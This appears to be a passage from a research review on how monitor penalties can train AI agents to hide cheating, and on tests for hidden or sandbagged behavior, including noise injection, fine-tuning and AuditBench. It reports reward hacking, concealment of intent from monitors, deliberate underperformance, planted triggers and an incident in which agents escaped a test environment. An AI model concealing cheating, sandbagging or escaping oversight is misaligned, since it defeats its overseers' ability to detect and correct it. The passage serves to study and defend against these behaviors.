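that is, when the drop in detection exceeds the cost of concealing. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, and that k and c are both 0.1. Open cheating then pays 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0, and concealed cheating pays 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. On a task that has no honest solution, honest work pays nothing, so training favors concealed cheating. Once the agent has switched, the monitor flags 30 percent of these attempts instead of 90 percent, although the agent cheats as often as before.

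The penalty can still work on other tasks. Suppose honest work has a net reward of 0.8, after a deduction of 0.2, on a task the agent is sure it can solve. This is more than the 0.5 it would get from concealed cheating. If the agent thinks the task has a probability w of being unsolvable, the expected reward for honest work is 0.8 · (1 − w). This falls below 0.5 once w exceeds 0.375, so the agent also cheats on solvable tasks when its estimate of w is above that threshold.

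Real benchmarks contain tasks that look impossible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. Hochberg notes that the incident does not show that training had selected for concealment.

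In the model, training makes an action more common in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If open cheating starts out y_O/y_K times as common as concealed cheating, concealed cheating overtakes it after a time

τ = ln(y_O / y_K) / [ s·q·(d_O − d_K − c) ]

where s is the learning rate and q is the share of unsolvable tasks. It takes only twice as long to overtake from one in a million as from one in a thousand. A penalty may therefore seem to work for a while and then fail without any rise in detected cheating as large as the original problem.

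A harsher penalty has mixed effects. Adding a penalty beyond the lost reward increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. In the example, the added penalty would have to exceed about 1.7 times the reward to give concealed cheating less expected reward than honest work, and more if the monitor sometimes flagged honest work. The developer can't calculate the necessary penalty from the monitor's own reports, because they don't show how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

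Hochberg considers two alternatives. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, by repairing the flaw that makes cheating succeed. Or the developer can keep the penalty and also pay the agent for correctly reporting that a task cannot be solved. With a report worth 0.7, the payoffs on a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable are:

| Action | No penalty | Penalty | Cheating never rewarded | Penalty plus reward for reports |
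|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Honest attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Removing the reward works at any level of detection, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about. Rewarding reports works only if a report earns more reward than concealed cheating, and developers have to check some reports so the agent doesn't give up on solvable tasks. Rewarding reports also worked less reliably in simulations of a single network that shared its weights across tasks. With the Adam optimizer, honest reports had not displaced concealed cheating by the end of any run, probably because training against false reports on solvable tasks also discouraged true ones. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

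### The penalized-reasoning experiment

Hochberg compares the model to a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which produced a similar result in a language model. The researchers trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering, to solve coding tasks. A second model read these thoughts, and the researchers penalized the first model whenever the second flagged cheating. After limited training, the penalized model was more capable and better aligned. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer stated its intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse. OpenAI now leaves rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, citing the risk that models would learn to hide their intent.

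The early success and later concealment fit the model, but the experiment didn't measure detection rates or costs, so it cannot confirm the condition d_O − d_K > c. It also doesn't show that the trained model had a hidden plan. Training may have removed only the sentences that led to penalties and left the habit of cheating in place.

Penalties do not always lead to concealment. In the Anthropic study, where the cheating was blatant and easy to detect, penalizing it with a classifier prevented both the cheating and the wider misalignment. Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalized models when a probe of their activations suggested deception. The pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on the full set of tests by more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest one. Those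 penalties applied from the beginning of training, whereas in the model, developers add the penalty after cheating has spread.

### Where these behaviors are stored

None of these studies locates a hidden behavior in unused units. MacDiarmid and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues observed what models did, and Hochberg's model has no neurons. The studies of sparse updates examined individual weights but did not connect them to a hidden behavior.

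Zhu and colleagues come closest to a claim about spare capacity. They found that training only small weights away from the main directions closely tracked ordinary reinforcement learning, while training only the main directions gave much worse results. Reinforcement learning seems to mostly make changes that disturb the existing computation little. But a small weight can belong to a neuron the model uses heavily, so changing small weights can still alter units already in use. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a study by Lasnier and colleagues of planted triggers that make a model switch languages. The attention heads that responded to the triggers overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language, so the switching relied on units already in use.

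A study that tested the idle-unit hypothesis directly would have to follow both the behavior and the units through training:

1. Before post-training, the researchers would list the units that are dead or dormant on a wide range of inputs, including code, several languages and agentic tasks.
2. They would then train the model with realistic data and rewards, without planting a trigger, and repeat the run with several seeds.
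3. They would look for misbehavior that ordinary tests miss, such as misalignment that appears only in agentic tasks.
4. In the trained model, they would return only the formerly idle units to their earlier weights and see whether the misbehavior disappeared while ordinary skills remained.
5. In the earlier model, they would install only the new weights of those units and see whether the misbehavior appeared.
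6. They would repeat both tests with busy units, matched for number and for the total size of their weight changes.

If only the formerly idle units passed both tests, and did so across seeds, ordinary training would have put a hidden behavior into spare capacity. If the busy units passed instead, the behavior would be in parts of the network that were already in use, though evaluations would still have missed it. If neither group was enough alone, the behavior would depend on connections between them. Jose and Stastny's open training environment could be used for a first version of this experiment, because it produces cheating and non-cheating runs from the same starting model. The results would not show how often such behavior arises in normal development, since the environment's tasks reward cheating by design.

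## Tests for behaviors that ordinary evaluations miss

Testers have to find a hidden behavior before they can locate the units that carry it. The simplest approach is to run many prompts and check the answers, but a rare behavior can take an impractical number of prompts to find.

### How many tests a rare behavior takes

The formula for silent neurons also applies to behaviors. If a behavior appears on a fraction q of queries, the chance of seeing it at least once in N randomly sampled tests is about 1 − e^(−qN). A behavior that appears once in 100,000 queries has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, and a 95 percent chance takes about 300,000 tests. If people use the model 100 million times, the behavior will appear about 1,000 times.

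Testers also have to recognize the behavior. With so many answers to check, they usually use another model as the grader, and as with weight audits, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a set of 300,000 tests with about three real cases would produce about 300 false alarms.

A behavior can occur at the same low rate for different reasons. Every prompt might have a tiny chance of producing it, or one prompt in 100,000 might produce it every time. Repeating the same prompts helps in the first case, but finding a rare trigger requires trying new ones.

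A test that samples only a few answers can miss a harmful behavior simply because it is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

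### Test prompts taken from real use

Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected to be difficult, so they show little about how often a behavior will appear in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would produce them after release.

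When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

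Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Changes in what users asked mattered less and would alone have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Outside researchers, who have no access to private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

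Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. This matters because signs of a test could determine whether a behavior appears. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of model behavior, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Simulation doesn't remove the sampling limit. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10 percent by the formula above.

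### Forecasting from the worst test results

Even a prompt that produces no bad answer in testing has some probability p of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict behavior that has not yet appeared. In most of their experiments they chose a specific harmful answer and computed its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They then converted each p into a score,

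ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a simple pattern for the highest scores under fairly general conditions. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

In this pattern, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base ten, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 2.25, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 should have a probability of about 2 percent.

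Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among up to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses were far larger. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

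The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Small changes in wording can badly violate this assumption. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. For a rewording with nearly the same meaning, the estimate was 19 percent.

The forecast could fail if the behavior depends on an exact trigger, even if the distributions match. The method works when some test prompts come closer than others to producing the behavior. Suppose instead that one prompt in a million contains a password that always produces it, and every other prompt has almost no chance of doing so. The ten highest scores among 1,000 tests would then almost certainly contain no information about the password.

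### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Repeated sampling is an expensive way to estimate p when p is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful answers, sample from that copy, and correct for the steering. With k sampled answers x_i, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) · P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original model and the steered copy give to that answer.

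Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and the steered copy does so 20% of the time. In 500 answers, the original would probably produce no harmful ones, while the copy would produce about 100. If each of those 100 is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, the estimated rate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000, which matches its actual rate.

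In tests on harmful requests, sycophancy and made-up facts, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It needs access to the weights, a grader, and examples of the behavior to compute the steering direction. It therefore suits known kinds of misbehavior that a model usually suppresses. It estimates the risk only for the prompts supplied, so if none of them contains the trigger a behavior needs, the correct estimate is close to zero.

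### Adding noise to the weights

A model can also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes detecting it by adding random noise to the model's weights.

Noise should lower the score of a model that is already doing its best. A sandbagging model also has some mechanism that overrides its ability, and noise may disrupt that mechanism first. Suppose one circuit pushes toward the right answer with strength 5 and another pushes away from it with strength 6, so the model answers wrongly. If noise weakens them to 4.5 and 4, the right answer wins. The noise has released a suppressed circuit. Most random changes will not have this effect, so the researchers tried about 100 noise levels five times each and recorded

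φ = best score with noise / score without noise

They tested models whose prompts told them to fail, and password-locked models, which were trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A password-locked Mistral-7B had a ratio of 3.12 on questions about hazardous knowledge without the password and 1.01 with it. They also tested Mistral Large after it read a note saying that a good mathematics score would prevent its deployment. Without noise, it solved 66.6 percent of 30 problems, while two of the noisy copies solved all of them. A simple classifier that used only φ reached 96.2 percent accuracy on models left out of its training.

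The largest ratios are partly misleading. One model, told to answer incorrectly, had a ratio of 10.3 on multiple-choice science questions, meaning its score with noise was 10.3 times its original score. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the original must have been below 10 percent. Random guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so noise that only scrambled the answers would have more than doubled the score without showing that the model knew the correct ones. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because guessing rarely solves such problems.

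Later results are mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organizations, tried the method on models trained to imitate a weaker model. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not. The spread within each group was larger than the difference between the averages, so a single ratio is weak evidence of underperformance. By contrast, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that noise could detect models they had trained to underperform. Tice and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken on harder tasks, where the ability itself is more fragile. The way a model learned to underperform may also matter.

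Noise can release an ability only if something is suppressing that ability during the test. Noise is unlikely to activate a circuit that responds only to a specific trigger, because a random change would have to reproduce the trigger's effect.

### Drawing out an ability by fine-tuning

Brief fine-tuning tests for a hidden ability more directly. If a model improves greatly after training on one or a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The relearning tests that followed gradient routing were based on the same reasoning.

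Taylor and colleagues tested this in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless its prompt began with a string of special tokens. Oak imitated a weaker model only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The other three models did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious.

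The second team had to identify the sandbaggers. At first it could question the models and read their activations but not train them, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It even named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, detected signs of deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives, so the team did not trust the results.

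The team then fine-tuned models on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it.

Honest models can also improve with fine-tuning, so a rise in score does not prove sandbagging. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Much of Oak's gain from fine-tuning may have been new learning or better use of an ability it had not hidden, because its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

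The choice of training task also matters. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score. Testers who did not train Oak on hacking exercises would have missed its hacking ability.

Reinforcement learning can fail even on the right task, because it reinforces only what the model tries. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training signal for attempt i is

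A_i = (r_i − average reward) / spread of rewards

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and provide no training signal. If a model makes a serious attempt only once in 10,000, about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would include a serious one.

Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid successful actions on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning on these tasks but kept their performance on related ones. Supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the hidden abilities, because its examples supplied the successful answers that the models had avoided.

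In both studies, researchers deliberately made the models underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that come to sandbag on their own. Testing for an unwanted tendency with fine-tuning is also harder than testing for an ability, because enough training can make almost any model misbehave. Testers therefore have to show that the training revealed the tendency rather than created it.

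### AuditBench: searching without knowing the behavior

Fine-tuning for an ability requires testers to know which ability to look for. AuditBench measures how well an AI agent can find a hidden behavior without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors at a time:

- **Visible in many conversations:** flattering the user, promoting itself, trying to create an emotional bond, agreeing with users who are wrong, growing far more cheerful as the conversation continues, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects.
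- **Tied to a subject:** withholding information when users might harm animals, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, criticizing specific AI regulations, and inventing citations about AI safety.
- **Tied to a task or user:** hard-coding answers to impossible programming tests, writing reward functions that a model can exploit, hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

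The models learned each behavior either from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They were then trained not to confess, either with only examples of evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalized confessions. Combining the behaviors with these training methods gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool:

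| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the auditor supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

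The helper wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. The gains came mainly from models trained on documents, which may reproduce similar documents when they continue raw text. For models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Success therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior, as it did in the tests by Szablewski and colleagues.

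Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases. On one document-trained model, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse dictionary. With raw-text completion with a helper, it found the bias in 15.

Some tools revealed useful evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent never tried raw-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Without the helper, the agent succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on the behaviors that the version with a helper reliably revealed.

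Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it questioned the models itself only about a third as often as before, and it found the animal-welfare behavior in 37 runs, down from 60. Steering toward honesty made some models report faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For the model that hard-coded programming answers, the sparse dictionary showed features about input and output formats in programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Recognizing that evidence fits a known behavior is much easier than inferring the behavior from the evidence.

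The success rates may overstate how well real audits would do. A run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, but a real auditor would have to find out which guess was right. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the model's answers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a version developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and a remainder:

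W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, V_c, of the layer's input and writes one direction, U_c, of its output. The remainder, Δ, is what the pieces do not account for. A separate network estimates each piece's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favors as few important pieces as possible and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage.

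The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had recognizable roles, and some spanned several attention heads. The researchers also used the pieces to make a predictable change to how the model handles emoticons. The largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters.

In principle, this approach has an advantage over sparse dictionaries, which leave gaps where activations are rare or absent. The pieces and the remainder always add up to the full weights, so a silent mechanism must be somewhere among them. But the method judges importance only on the data it runs. Take a matrix with two mechanisms,

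W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ

where ordinary text activates the direction e₁ and only a trigger activates e₂. On ordinary text the second term contributes nothing. The method could leave it in Δ, which it always treats as removable, or make it a separate piece with an importance of zero. It could even merge the two into one piece if both write to the same output direction. The outputs on ordinary text would be the same in all these cases.

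Training penalizes a large remainder, which might push a strong silent mechanism into its own pieces. An auditor could then look for pieces that are large but never important, and their input directions might give a clue to the trigger. This follows from the method's definition, not from an experiment. Many such pieces could be harmless leftovers from training, so the search could produce false alarms, as weight audits do.

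### Which tests can find which conditions

An unaltered dead unit has no learned behavior to find. For the other conditions, most of these studies measured how models behaved, not which units caused the behavior. The second and third columns below are therefore inferences from how each test works, and the last column gives the measured results.

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
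| Sampling realistic prompts | Rarely active or dormant units, if the prompts include the inputs they respond to | Dead units; suppressed circuits that no prompt releases | Williams and colleagues would have found calculator hacking before release, but one forecast rate was 21 times too low |
| Forecasting from the worst results | Suppressed circuits or rarely active units, if some test prompts come close to the behavior | Dead units; dormant units with an exact trigger | Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten in 72 to 86 percent of forecasts |
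| Sampling from a steered copy | Suppressed circuits for a known kind of behavior | Dead units; dormant or rarely active units whose trigger is missing | Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Adding noise | Suppressed abilities, if the suppression operates during the test | Dead units; dormant or rarely active units whose trigger is missing | Clear differences for Tice and colleagues, weak ones for Taylor and colleagues |
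| Fine-tuning on correct examples | Suppressed abilities on a known task | Dead units; abilities on tasks that nobody thought to test | Taylor and colleagues unlocked both sandbagging models, but some honest models also improved; Jang and colleagues quickly restored abilities that reinforcement learning had missed |
| Auditing agents | Rarely active or dormant units, if the agent finds the right context; some suppressed circuits | Dead units; dormant units with a trigger the agent never tries | Sheshadri and colleagues report success in 22.3 to 58.0 percent of runs, depending on the tool |
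| Parameter decomposition | Rarely active units, if the data include their inputs; possibly traces of dormant ones | The function of anything silent on all the data | Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter model; its use on silent mechanisms is an inference |
| Weight audit | Dead or dormant neurons that someone has conspicuously altered | Suppressed circuits and behaviors spread over ordinary weights | Zeng and colleagues caught most altered models but also flagged some clean ones |
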